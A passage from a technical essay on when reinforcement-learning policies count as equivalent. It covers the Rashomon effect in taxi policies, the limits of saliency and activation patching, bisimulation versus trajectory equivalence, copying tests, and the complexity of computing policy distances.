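In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where different models fit the same data about equally well but suggest different explanations. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for the effect in policies that behave identically.

They used one environment, in which a taxi must collect and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The state has ten features, including the taxi's coordinates, its fuel and the passenger's destination, and there are six actions. The first job is always the same, later ones are random, and a run ends after a set number of jobs.

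A program called Storm computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs. Gross and colleagues recorded the policy's action in every state and trained 100 neural networks, each with a different random seed, to imitate it. The resulting policies were deterministic and had no memory.

The researchers compared the policies exactly using the tool COOL-MC. It starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. This gives the induced Markov chain without relying on a sample of runs. The policies fell into ten groups, with identical chains within each group. The largest group contained 82 policies, all certain to complete five jobs, while the other 18 policies could fail.

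On the states checked, the 82 policies are bisimilar by construction. Matching each state in one policy's chain with the same state in another's satisfies the definition of bisimulation, even if the states and actions are visible. The policies also have no memory that could be added to the chain to tell them apart.

Gross and colleagues looked for internal differences using saliency, which measures how much a small change in each input feature would affect a network's output. They combined the scores over all states in the training data and ranked the ten features for each policy. The rankings often differed between policies with identical chains. They list 21 policies that shared their ranking with at least one other, and these had nine different rankings. All nine placed the same four features at the top, and two differed only in which of the taxi's coordinates came third.

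Gross and colleagues then raised the number of jobs for five policies with different rankings. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
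| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice among their actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With six or seven jobs, the majority vote did better than a policy picked at random. With eight jobs, the majority vote always failed, while policy 2 sometimes succeeded.

In the last row, Storm finds the best way to choose among the actions that at least one of the five policies would take in the new task. The result shows that these actions include enough good ones, but the networks don't identify them on their own. The method does save computation, because Storm had to search only 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

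### Different computation or different actions?

The five policies must have acted differently in some states that the five-job check never reached, such as those after the fifth job. A memoryless policy's success depends only on its actions in the states it can reach, so if the policies had acted alike in every state of the longer task, they would have had equal success rates. Gross and colleagues instead interpret the results as internal differences that show up when the environment changes.

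So the policies differed in behaviour, and a longer check would have found the differences. The same was true of the two agents that had only passed a sign pointing left. Differences in computation presumably explain why the networks generalised differently, but the experiment doesn't show that the saliency rankings capture those differences. A direct test would check whether policies with the same ranking tend to fail at the same number of jobs. Gross and colleagues leave the link between rankings and particular changes of environment to future work.

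Gross and colleagues computed the rankings over every state in the training data but checked the policies' agreement only in states reachable during the five-job task. Differences between two policies' rankings may therefore partly reflect different actions in other states.

### What saliency can miss

Saliency can also differ between policies that agree on every input. Suppose a taxi should set off only if it has both a passenger and enough fuel. Let $p$ be 1 if it has a passenger and 0 otherwise, and define $f$ the same way for enough fuel. One network computes $2p+f-2.5$, another computes $p+2f-2.5$, and under either policy the taxi sets off if the result is positive. The two policies give the same action for all four inputs, but the passenger has the higher saliency in the first network and the fuel has the higher saliency in the second.

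The scores also depend on units. If we record fuel in millilitres instead of litres and adjust the network to match, its saliency for fuel falls by a factor of 1,000 without any change in its actions.

The top feature in all 21 rankings that Gross and colleagues list is a flag called "done". If this flag marks the end of a run, as its name suggests, it has the same value whenever the taxi chooses an action. It could then have a high saliency score without explaining why the taxi makes different choices.

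### Comparing hidden representations

Comparing internal activity directly can make two networks look different even when they compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, and a layer of 64 neurons has about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Similarly, one agent might store "left" as 0 and "right" as 1, while another uses the opposite code. Wilson's definition, which compares memories directly, would treat these agents as different. It also applies only to policies with the same set of possible memories, so it can't compare agents whose architectures store different kinds of memory.

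Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect a shared algorithm without first identifying it. They create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how closely a linear transformation can map one network's internal activity onto another's. The transformation removes differences such as the order of the neurons. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be about as close to the second as to the first, giving a score near 1. The score is 0 if every variant is closer to its own original.

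To test the method, they hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two used counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all more than 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

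The method can therefore separate algorithms that give nearly the same answers. But generating the variants requires knowing which parts of a network matter, and this was easier to work out here than in most trained networks. The parts of a network that carry out a task are called a circuit. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms.

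### What interventions on activations add

Researchers can test whether a network uses part of its internal activity by changing that part during a run. A common method is activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as replacing part of the activity at an intermediate layer. For example, an experimenter could save the maze sign reader's memory after a left sign and copy it into a run with a right sign. If the agent then turns left, the copied memory affects its choice. Another method, ablation, removes or disables part of the activity.

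Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show why such tests are necessary. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training.

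On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, some networks followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A few used only the first bracket, although they didn't do this on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues then examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much weight it gives to each symbol. Some heads responded to nesting errors, for instance by giving more weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but ablation showed that some types of these heads suppress the rule. Networks that follow the same rule can therefore contain similar-looking heads with opposite effects.

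In a second task, 79 language models turned English statements into questions. Attention patterns again predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar sentences, but ablating the heads didn't change the model's behaviour on those sentences.

An internal pattern can therefore help predict what a network will do in a new environment even if the pattern doesn't cause the behaviour. Showing that two networks compute their outputs the same way requires evidence about causes.

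Interventions also have limits. Li and colleagues found that the effects of ablation in a test using only familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effects in a test using only unfamiliar ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining tests of whether patching restores the behaviour, whether ablation destroys it, and whether the results hold for new examples. It warns that patching can create internal states that never occur in normal use, and that several circuits may produce the same behaviour.

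Suppose an agent stores the sign's direction in two places and turns right only if both show "right". In a run with a left sign, changing either copy alone to "right" has no effect, so an experimenter who tries them one at a time might conclude that the agent uses neither. Changing both makes the agent turn right. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* makes the general point that which mechanisms an experiment can distinguish depends on which internal states it produces.

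## When bisimulation sees more than trajectories do

Two policies can produce the same distribution of trajectories without being bisimilar if the agent's memory counts as part of its state. Suppose an agent walks down a hall to a junction, turns left or right, and takes the same turn at every later junction. Policy E (early) tosses a fair coin to choose the turn as it sets off, and keeps the result in memory. Policy L (late) has a blank memory until it reaches the first junction, where it tosses the coin and stores the result.

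L is the policy equivalent to E under Kuhn's theorem, so L and E give each trajectory the same probability in every environment with these observations and actions.

### Calculating the distance

Let the induced chains include memory, let only observations and actions be visible, and let any visible difference cost 1, the maximum. States with different observations are then at distance 1. For states $x$ and $y$ with the same observation,

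$$d(x,y)=\min_{\omega}\sum\omega\big((a,x'),(b,y')\big)\,c\big((a,x'),(b,y')\big).$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the ways of pairing one policy's next action and state with the other's. The function $c$ is 1 if the actions $a$ and $b$ differ, and $d(x',y')$ if they are the same. Without a discount factor, this equation can have several solutions. The bisimilarity distance is the smallest solution, which we reach by starting from $d = 0$ and applying the formula repeatedly.

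For E and L we can work backwards from the turn:

1. After the turn, both policies have their direction in memory and follow it. An E that has turned left is at distance 0 from an L that has turned left, and likewise for right.
2. At the junction, E with "left" in memory turns left for certain, while L turns left half the time. Half of the probability pairs a left turn with a left turn, at no cost. The other half has to pair a left turn with a right turn, at a cost of 1. The distance is $0.5\times0+0.5\times1=0.5$. It is also 0.5 if E has "right" in memory.
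3. In the hall, both policies walk on. E moves to each of its two junction states with probability 0.5, and L moves to its only one. There is just one way to pair these, so the distance is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$.

The 0.5 is the probability that the two policies' records diverge when their random draws are paired one step at a time to keep the records equal for as long as possible. At the junction, E's turn is already settled but L's coin is still fair, so the records diverge half the time. Total variation also allows draws from different steps to be paired, so L's later toss can be given the same result as E's earlier one, and the distance between the trajectory distributions is 0.

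The distance grows with the number of doors. If the agents choose among $m$ equally likely doors, E's stored door matches L's later choice with probability $1/m$, and the distance is $1-1/m$. With 100 doors it is 0.99, although the trajectories still have the same distribution.

Discounting would hide some of this. If the junction were ten steps away, a factor of 0.9 per step in the hall would reduce the distance for two turns to about 0.17.

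### When the record determines the memory

E differs from L because E's memory contains something that the record of the run doesn't. Suppose instead that the next internal state is a fixed function of the previous one, the action and the new observation:

$$h'=f(h,a,o').$$

If each policy also starts in a fixed internal state, the history determines its memory. If two such policies give every action the same probability after every possible history, they are bisimilar in every environment, even when the chains include their memories.

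To prove this, we match internal states by history, as with a policy and its lookup table. Let $h_1(\eta)$ and $h_2(\eta)$ be the two policies' internal states after history $\eta$. For each history $\eta$ and each environment state $s$ possible after it, we relate $(s,h_1(\eta))$ in the first chain to $(s,h_2(\eta))$ in the second. Related pairs share $s$, so they have the same observation and the same reward for each action. By assumption, they also have the same probability of each action.

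After action $a$, the environment moves to each state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ in both chains. Both policies then receive the same observation $o'$, so their memories become $h_1(\eta a o')$ and $h_2(\eta a o')$. The relation also links $(s', h_1(\eta a o'))$ to $(s', h_2(\eta a o'))$, so every possible next state of one chain is related to an equally likely next state of the other.

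A bisimulation has to be an equivalence relation, so we put all states connected by a series of such links into one class. Any two linked states have the same probability of taking a given action and entering a given class, so all states in the same class do too. The classes therefore satisfy the definition of bisimulation.

Bisimilar policies always have equal trajectories, so the two standards coincide for policies of this kind. In a single environment, we need to apply the argument only to the histories that can occur there.

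E doesn't meet the condition. After it walks down the hall and sees the junction, its memory may hold "left" or "right", and no function of the record can give both answers.

The proof also assumes that both policies act in the same environment. Suppose one simulator draws all its random events when a run starts and another draws each event when it is due. A bisimulation that includes the simulators' hidden states may then distinguish two copies of the same policy, one running in each simulator, because the simulators differ in the way E and L do.

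### Comparing beliefs instead of states

The same reasoning underlies a result that Castro and Panangaden proved in 2009 for partially observed environments. They compared belief states, which assign a probability to each hidden state based on what an observer has seen so far. Given a belief, an action and an observation, Bayes' rule yields exactly one new belief.

In their definition, two beliefs are strongly bisimilar if every action gives the same distribution of rewards and the same probability of each observation under both, and the new beliefs after any given action and observation are again strongly bisimilar. Castro and Panangaden proved that this holds exactly when, for every fixed sequence of actions, each sequence of rewards and observations has the same probability under both beliefs.

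One direction follows from splitting a trajectory into its first step and the rest. If $b'$ is the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $\alpha$ is what follows, then

$$\Pr(r,o,\alpha\mid b)=\Pr(r\mid b,a)\,\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,\Pr(\alpha\mid b').$$

If two beliefs give the same left-hand side for every trajectory, they also give the same first two factors on the right. Dividing by these factors shows that the updated beliefs also agree on everything that follows. The formula assumes that the reward reveals nothing about the hidden state beyond what the observation reveals. If it reveals more, it has to count as part of the observation.

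Castro and Panangaden also tried a weaker definition, which requires equal probabilities of entering each class of beliefs but doesn't tie the class to the observation. Suppose one process shows 1 then 3, or 2 then 4, with probability 0.5 each, and a second shows 1 then 4, or 2 then 3, also with probability 0.5 each. In both, the first observation is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the next state is equally likely to be one that leads to 3 or one that leads to 4. The weaker definition therefore relates the two processes, even though the sequence 1, 3 occurs in half of the first process's runs and never in the second's. Rosas and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it also checks outputs and classes separately.

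We can apply the strong definition to policies by treating the policy's memory as the hidden state. An observer who has watched E reach the junction considers E's memory equally likely to hold "left" or "right". An observer who has watched L knows that L's memory is blank. Both observers predict the same turns, and after any turn both expect the agent to repeat it, so the two beliefs are strongly bisimilar. Bisimulation separates E from L only when it compares their actual memories rather than an observer's beliefs about them.

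*Equivalence of Labeled Markov Chains* (Doyen, 2008) presents the same result for chains with visible labels. It tracks the probability of each state given the labels so far, and shows that two such distributions are bisimilar exactly when they give every label sequence the same probability. In one of its examples, restated for the hall, an agent partially commits to a direction as it sets off. With probability 0.25 it acquires a 0.2 chance of turning left, and with probability 0.75 it acquires a 0.6 chance. Overall it turns left with probability $0.05+0.45=0.5$, just as L does.

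This leaning agent is equivalent to L at the level of distributions but not bisimilar to it at the level of individual states. Its two leanings differ from L's fair coin by 0.3 and 0.1, so the state-level distance is $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times0.1=0.15$. *Probabilistic Bisimulation* argues from several applications that a definition based on distributions can be more useful than the usual one. The distribution-based definition suits someone who is comparing policies and will only watch them run.

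### Which agents make private random choices

An ordinary recurrent network computes its next memory from the old memory, the new observation and sometimes its last action. Its only randomness is in how it samples actions, which are in the record. The proof therefore applies, and bisimulation can't reveal any difference between two such policies that a comparison over all histories would miss, though it can make the comparison easier.

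Small changes can break the condition by making the network's memory depend on something random that the record doesn't show. Random noise in the memory does this. So does a slipping motor, if the network stores the action it selected while the record lists the action that happened.

A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator with a stored state. If that state counts as part of the memory, L's turn is also settled before L enters the hall, and E and L become bisimilar. We can distinguish them only if we treat each draw as new.

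Bisimulation may reveal more than trajectories do about an agent that samples a hidden internal plan and then follows it. One example is a robot that randomly picks one of several routes at the entrance of a building and stores its choice. Another is a world-action model that follows one imagined future for many steps.

The same distinction should apply to agents built on language models, though this is inferred from the proof, not found by experiment. A language model samples text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and its internal activity depends on the text so far. Suppose a user asks the agent to think of a number from 1 to 10 and answer questions about it. If the agent writes a number in a private scratchpad that the record omits, it resembles E.

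A language model that writes nothing down has nowhere to keep a random choice. Its internal activity may favour one number, but it would favour the same number every time it read the same text. Any randomness in the answer comes from sampling the later words, as with L. If the record includes the scratchpad, the first agent is also a policy whose memory is determined by the record.

### Can anyone observe the difference?

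Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether the extra distinctions bisimulation makes are observable. Two programs are usually considered different if replacing one with the other inside a larger program can change the results. In *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003) found that bisimulation separates some programs that can replace each other without changing the results.

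In one of their examples, two processes both do $a$, then $b$, and then either $c$ or $d$. In the first, both endings always remain possible until it does $b$. The second can behave the same way, but it can also reach a state after $a$ from which $d$ can no longer follow, so the two aren't bisimilar.

Yet Bloom and colleagues proved that swapping one of these processes for the other never changes which sequences of actions a larger program can produce. The proof covers programs built from a very general class of operations, including some that copy a running process and some that react when a process can't act. An operation that signals whenever two processes aren't bisimilar would distinguish these two, but Bloom and colleagues reject it because it assumes what is in dispute.

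They conclude that programs should count as different only if the difference shows "at the terminal". They still value bisimulation as a proof method. Bloom used it to verify a scheme for compiling programs into silicon, and the stronger result was no harder to prove than the weaker one.

Copying doesn't help in their example because the processes have no probabilities. If a tester copies a process after $a$ and sees the ending $c$ in every copy, $d$ may still be possible, since nothing determines how often a possible ending should appear.

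Abramsky (1987) had already described tests strong enough to capture bisimulation for such processes. Bernardo, Sangiorgi and Vignudelli (2014) explain in *On the Discriminating Power of Testing Equivalences for Reactive Probabilistic Systems* that the tester must be able to see when a process refuses an action, copy the process mid-run, and collect the results of all possible runs from some point onwards. The last ability is called global testing.

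In *Equivalences on Observable Processes*, Ulidowski accepts the first two abilities but rejects global testing. Copying is finite, since the tester makes a limited number of copies, experiments on each and combines the results. Global testing requires seeing every possible run, and nobody can be sure of having done that. Ulidowski notes that Milner likened global testing to controlling the weather.

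This objection has less force for policies, whose choices do have probabilities. A tester can estimate how likely each outcome is by repeating a test, without seeing every possible run. Larsen and Skou used this to show that tests with copying can separate any two processes that aren't bisimilar, provided all transition probabilities are multiples of some fixed number. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues removed this condition and extended the result to continuous state spaces in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (2005).

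For policies, then, the dispute is mainly about whether a tester can copy a process partway through a run. Rerunning it from the start isn't enough to tell E from L. In *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007) studied testers who run a process many times, record its actions and apply statistical tests to the records. They proved that such testers can separate two processes only if their distributions of records differ, and E and L have the same distribution.

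### A copying test in the hall

To test an agent from the hall, we can stop it just before the junction, save its memory and the state of the environment, and continue the run twice with new random numbers. Two continuations of E always turn the same way because both read the same stored result, whereas two continuations of L agree half the time because each tosses its own coin.

The table adds the leaning agent from Doyen's example. "Distance" is the bisimilarity distance from L.

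| Agent | One run turns left | Both continuations turn left | Continuations agree | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaning agent | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A tester can quickly tell E from L, because if L continues eight times from one saved point, all eight turns agree with probability $2\times0.5^8$, or less than 1 per cent. The leaning agent is harder to tell from L, because distinguishing an agreement rate of 0.56 from 0.5 takes several hundred pairs of continuations.

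The tester has to save the agents after E's toss and before L's. If the tester saves E before it sets off, each copy tosses its own coin and the copies agree only half the time. A tester who doesn't know when an agent makes its choices therefore has to try saving at several points.

van Breugel and colleagues give a similar example, in which two processes behave alike in every test without copies but pass a test with two copies with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. Their general tests use only two constructions. A tester can try an action and then continue with another test, or copy the process and run a separate test on each copy. For a policy, "trying an action" can mean showing it an observation and counting a success if it takes that action. The probability that state $x$ passes is

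$$\Pr(x,\,a\cdot t)=\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\Pr(x',t),$$

$$\Pr(x,\,\langle t_1,t_2\rangle)=\Pr(x,t_1)\,\Pr(x,t_2).$$

In the first line, $P(x'\mid x,a)$ is the probability that the process accepts $a$ and moves to $x'$. The second line is a product because the copies run independently. Two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with equal probability.

Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, found an elementary proof for processes with finitely many states. Suppose that two states pass every test with equal probability. After some action, the first enters class $i$ with probability $u_i$ and the second with probability $v_i$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a state in class $i$ passes a test $t$. It then passes $t$ on all of $m$ copies with probability $p_i^m$. The two starting states get equal results for every $m$, so

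$$\sum_i(u_i-v_i)\,p_i^m=0\qquad\text{for }m=1,2,\dots$$

If there are $n$ classes and the $p_i$ are all different and positive, the first $n$ of these equations force $u_i=v_i$ for every class. The two states therefore have the same probability of entering each class, which is what bisimulation requires. Deng and Feng also give an algorithm that combines tests until the classes have different chances of passing. It may leave some classes with no chance of passing, and they handle those by repeating the argument.

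Copying reveals more because, by the equations, a run without copies gives only the average of $p_i$, while two copies give the average of its square. At the junction, the chance of turning left is 0 or 1 with equal odds for E, and always 0.5 for L. The average is 0.5 for both, but the average of the square is 0.5 for E and 0.25 for L.

As we would expect from the coincidence proof, a tester learns nothing new by copying a policy whose memory is determined by the record. If the record shows that the policy turns left with probability 0.7 after some history, the tester can calculate, without making any copies, that two copies saved at that point would both turn left with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

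### Equivalences that ignore when the coin falls

Some researchers think it is a fault to separate E from L, and have designed tests that don't. *Testing Probabilistic Processes* (Georgievska and Andova, 2009) describes a machine that tosses a fair coin and a user who presses a button for heads or tails, winning a prize if the guess is right. One version of the machine tosses the coin before the user presses a button, and the other tosses it afterwards. The user can't see the coin, so the chance of winning is 0.5 with either version.

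Many earlier theories of probabilistic testing distinguished the machines because they considered every way of choosing the button, including ways that depend on the machine's hidden state. With the early toss, a chooser who can see the coin can win every time or lose every time, so the chance of winning ranges from 0 to 1. With the late toss, the chance is always 0.5 because the coin hasn't been tossed when the button is chosen.

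Georgievska and Andova prevent this by giving each button a weight that stays the same whatever the coin shows. If the weights are $h$ for heads and $t$ for tails, the user's chance of winning against the early toss is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{h}{h+t}+\frac12\cdot\frac{t}{h+t}=\frac12.$$

Georgievska and Andova (2010) proved in a follow-up, *Testing Reactive Probabilistic Processes*, that two processes are equivalent under such tests exactly when their ready traces match. A ready trace lists the actions taken and the menu of actions available before each one. Given the same earlier trace, both processes must offer each next menu with the same probability. Letting testers make random choices of their own doesn't help them distinguish processes, so a finite set of tests is enough for a finite process.

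A bystander in the hall who sees only the trajectory so far and bets on the agent's turn wins half the time against either E or L. If the bystander can also read the agent's memory, the bet always wins against E, which has already flipped its coin, but still wins only half the time against L. A safety monitor with access to memory can therefore stop E in the hall before a dangerous left turn, but with L it has to wait until the junction.

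Tests without copying might be as powerful as bisimulation if the tester's choices can depend on hidden states. Bernardo and colleagues studied tests in which the tester makes both free and random choices, and compared the highest and lowest chances of success. They conjectured that these tests separate every pair of processes that probabilistic bisimulation separates. Even if they are right, this wouldn't help someone who sees only actions, because the free choices can use information that person doesn't have.

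### When saved states make copying realistic

Whether a copying test is realistic depends on who runs it. Judging from how the test works, a developer can often run it in a simulator by saving the agent and its environment mid-run and continuing from that point as many times as necessary. The developer only has to restore the agent's memory, not understand it. The difference between E and L then does show "at the terminal".

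The save must include the agent's memory as well as the environment. If the agent stores its plan in a file or on another machine, the developer must save that too, or one continuation could change what the next one reads. Each continuation also needs new random numbers. If the developer restores the random-number generator along with everything else, two continuations of L will get the same toss result and always agree, as two continuations of E do.

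Randomness in the environment can cause the opposite error. If a door in the hall opens at random, two continuations of E may act differently because they receive different observations. The developer can avoid this by giving both the same observations.

Copying an agent partway through a run can reveal a difference that replaying the run misses. Suppose someone can't save the agent's memory and instead restarts it, feeding it the same observations until it reaches the junction. E tosses a new coin each time it starts, so its replays agree only half the time, and the test can't distinguish it from L. Replaying works as well as copying only if the record determines the agent's memory, and in that case neither reveals anything that the trajectories don't.

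Copying is harder outside a simulator. An engineer could load one robot's memory into two identical robots in identical halls, but nobody can save a busy street and run it twice. A developer can run a true copying test on a language-model agent by saving the whole text, including the private scratchpad. A user who resends only the visible conversation is replaying it, so if the agent then names a different number, the user can't conclude that its scratchpad held no number the first time.

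## Computing the comparisons from imperfect models

A copying test only samples an agent's behaviour. If the environment and the policy's memory have finitely many states and we know every probability, we can calculate the comparisons instead. Only some of these calculations are fast, and a fast one can give a badly wrong answer when the probabilities are estimates.

### Known probabilities: equality is easy, distance is hard

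Two policies can produce infinitely many trajectories, but checking a few is enough to decide whether they are trajectory-equivalent. We put the two induced chains side by side, with $n$ states in total, and label each step with its observation, action and reward. For a sequence of labels $w$, let $v_w$ be the list of probabilities of producing $w$ from each of the $n$ states. The policies give $w$ the same probability if

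$$\pi_1\cdot v_w=\pi_2\cdot v_w,$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their starting distributions over states. If this equation holds for several lists, it also holds for every weighted sum of them. Among lists of $n$ numbers, at most $n$ can be independent of one another, so at most $n$ equations settle the question.

To find them, we start with the empty sequence, whose list is all ones, and put each possible label in front of it. We keep a new sequence only if its list isn't a weighted sum of the lists we already have. We then extend each sequence we keep in the same way, and stop when there are none left to extend. In *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, Chen and Kiefer (2014) trace work on this problem back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger in 1961 and note that the method takes polynomial time.

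It is much harder to calculate how far apart two inequivalent policies are. Suppose two agents repeatedly turn left, turn right or stop for good. At each step, the first turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.25 and stops with probability 0.25. The second swaps the probabilities of left and right. In this example from Chen and Kiefer, restated for agents, the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is $\sqrt2/4\approx0.354$. The event that best separates the agents is "at least as many left turns as right turns". No tester with a fixed amount of memory can check for this event in every run, because the difference between the number of left and right turns can grow without limit.

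Irrational distances like this one help explain the difficulty. Chen and Kiefer combine several such pairs to show that deciding whether the distance reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Whether that problem is in NP had been an open question since 1976. They also show that the threshold problem is NP-hard, and they leave open whether any algorithm can solve it in all cases.

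They do give an algorithm that approximates the distance as closely as we like. It calculates the distance between the first $k$ steps of the trajectories, which is a lower bound. For an upper bound, it matches as much of the probability remaining after $k$ steps as it can between states with identical futures. For the two agents above, the bounds after two steps are 0.25 and 0.625, and both approach 0.354 as $k$ grows. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with $k$, and approximating the distance to a number of digits that grows with the size of the chain is NP-hard.

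| Question about two known, finite chains | Cost |
|---|---|
| Are they trajectory-equivalent? | Polynomial time |
| Is their total variation distance 1? | Polynomial time |
| Does their total variation distance reach a given threshold? | NP-hard |
| Are they bisimilar? | Polynomial time |
| What is their bisimilarity distance? | Polynomial time |

The second row is another result of Chen and Kiefer. At distance 1, an observer who watches a single endless run can tell with certainty which policy produced it.

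### An upper bound that is easier to compute

The last row of the table refers to the undiscounted distance used for policies E and L, in which any visible difference counts as 1. Chen and Kiefer say that Di Chen, Franck van Breugel and James Worrell proved in 2012 that this distance is never smaller than the total variation distance between trajectories.

To see why, we can run the two policies together, pairing their random draws one step at a time so that each run still follows its own policy's probabilities. If the two records are identical, any event happens in both runs or in neither, so an event's probabilities under the two policies can differ by at most the probability that the records differ. The bisimilarity distance is the smallest probability of differing records that any step-by-step pairing achieves, so it is an upper bound on the total variation distance.

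The bound can be very loose. For E and L it is 0.5 when the true distance is 0, and with 100 doors it is 0.99. Hidden random choices are not the only cause, since the two agents that turn or stop have no memory at all. At each step, we can pair left with left, right with right and stop with stop, each with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.25 pairs a left turn with a right turn. The bisimilarity distance therefore satisfies

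$$d=0.25+0.5\,d,$$

which gives $d=0.5$, compared with a total variation distance of 0.354. The total variation distance is smaller because, as with E and L, it also allows draws from different steps to be paired.

For policies whose memory is a fixed function of the record, bisimulation and trajectory comparisons identify the same policies as equivalent, but they can give different measures of how much two policies differ.

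### Bisimulation metrics as a game

The usual way to compute discounted metrics on MDPs is to apply the metric's formula repeatedly until the distances converge. In April 2026 Pérez showed that computing these metrics is a special case of planning in a robust MDP, where an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set to minimize the agent's return.

Each state of the robust MDP is a pair $(s,t)$ of states from the original MDP. The agent picks an action $a$ and earns a constant multiple of the reward difference $|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|$. The opponent then picks a coupling of the two next-state distributions, which determines the next pair. The agent maximizes the total reward and the opponent minimizes it, matching the maximum over actions and the minimum over couplings in the metric's formula. The value of each pair is therefore the distance between its two states.

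This allows a faster algorithm called robust policy iteration. It fixes the agent's action for every pair, solves one large linear program to find the resulting values, improves the actions and repeats. Pérez tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole.

| Grid | Pairs of states | Fixed-point iteration | Robust policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
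| 5 × 5 | 625 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 5,298 seconds | 392 seconds |
| 20 × 20 | 160,000 | No result after two hours | Ran out of memory |

Robust policy iteration was 22 times faster than fixed-point iteration on the small grid and 13 times faster on the medium one. It needed about seven rounds, compared with 143 for fixed-point iteration. It ran out of memory on the largest grid because its linear program covers all pairs at once.

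Comparing two fixed policies is easier because the agent in this game has no actions left to choose, but the policies' memory makes the problem larger. With 400 environment states and ten memory states, each policy's chain has 4,000 states, which gives 16 million pairs to compare. For much larger problems, researchers train neural networks to estimate the distances.

### A tiny probability can move the distance from 0 to 1

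In practice, the probabilities are often estimated from data. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which any error, however small, changes the answer completely. In a version for policies, two robots patrol a landing at the top of a staircase. The first never steps towards the stairs. The second steps towards them with probability $\varepsilon$ at each time step. If it does, it falls and stays at the bottom.

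If $\varepsilon=0$, the policies are bisimilar and their distance is 0. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, the second robot is certain to fall eventually and the first never will. The undiscounted distance satisfies

$$d=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,d,$$

so it is 1. An engineer who has watched the second robot for 300 steps without a fall can be 95 per cent confident only that $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. The distance could still be either 0 or 1.

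Discounting removes the jump. If we multiply the distance between next states by a factor $c$, the equation becomes $d=c\,(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,d)$, with the solution

$$d=\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{1-c\,(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $c=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $0.009/0.109\approx0.083$, and it shrinks to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. Fatmi and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Manfred Jaeger and others that discounted distances are always continuous in this sense.

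But this small distance understates the risk of a fall in a long run. We can read $c$ as the probability that the run continues after each step, so the discounted distance is the probability that the robot falls before the run is cut off. With $c=0.9$, the cut-off comes after ten steps on average. The robot falls with probability 0.63 in a patrol of 100 steps and 0.99 in a patrol of 500. Raising $c$ to 0.99 gives a distance of 0.50, and raising it to 0.999 gives 0.91. A developer who takes $c$ from the training discount may therefore be falsely reassured about a long deployment.

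The jump can occur without a new kind of event. Another of the paper's examples compares infinite tosses of a fair coin with those of a coin that lands on tails with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$. The undiscounted distance is again 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$, because the long-run share of tails distinguishes the two coins.

### Robust bisimilarity

In other cases, a small error does little harm. Suppose two robots are in a room and leave it at each step with probabilities $p$ and $p+\varepsilon$. Once outside, they are in the same state and have the same future. The distance is then

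$$d=\frac{\varepsilon}{p+\varepsilon}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 0.02. The robots soon leave, so the error has little time to show.

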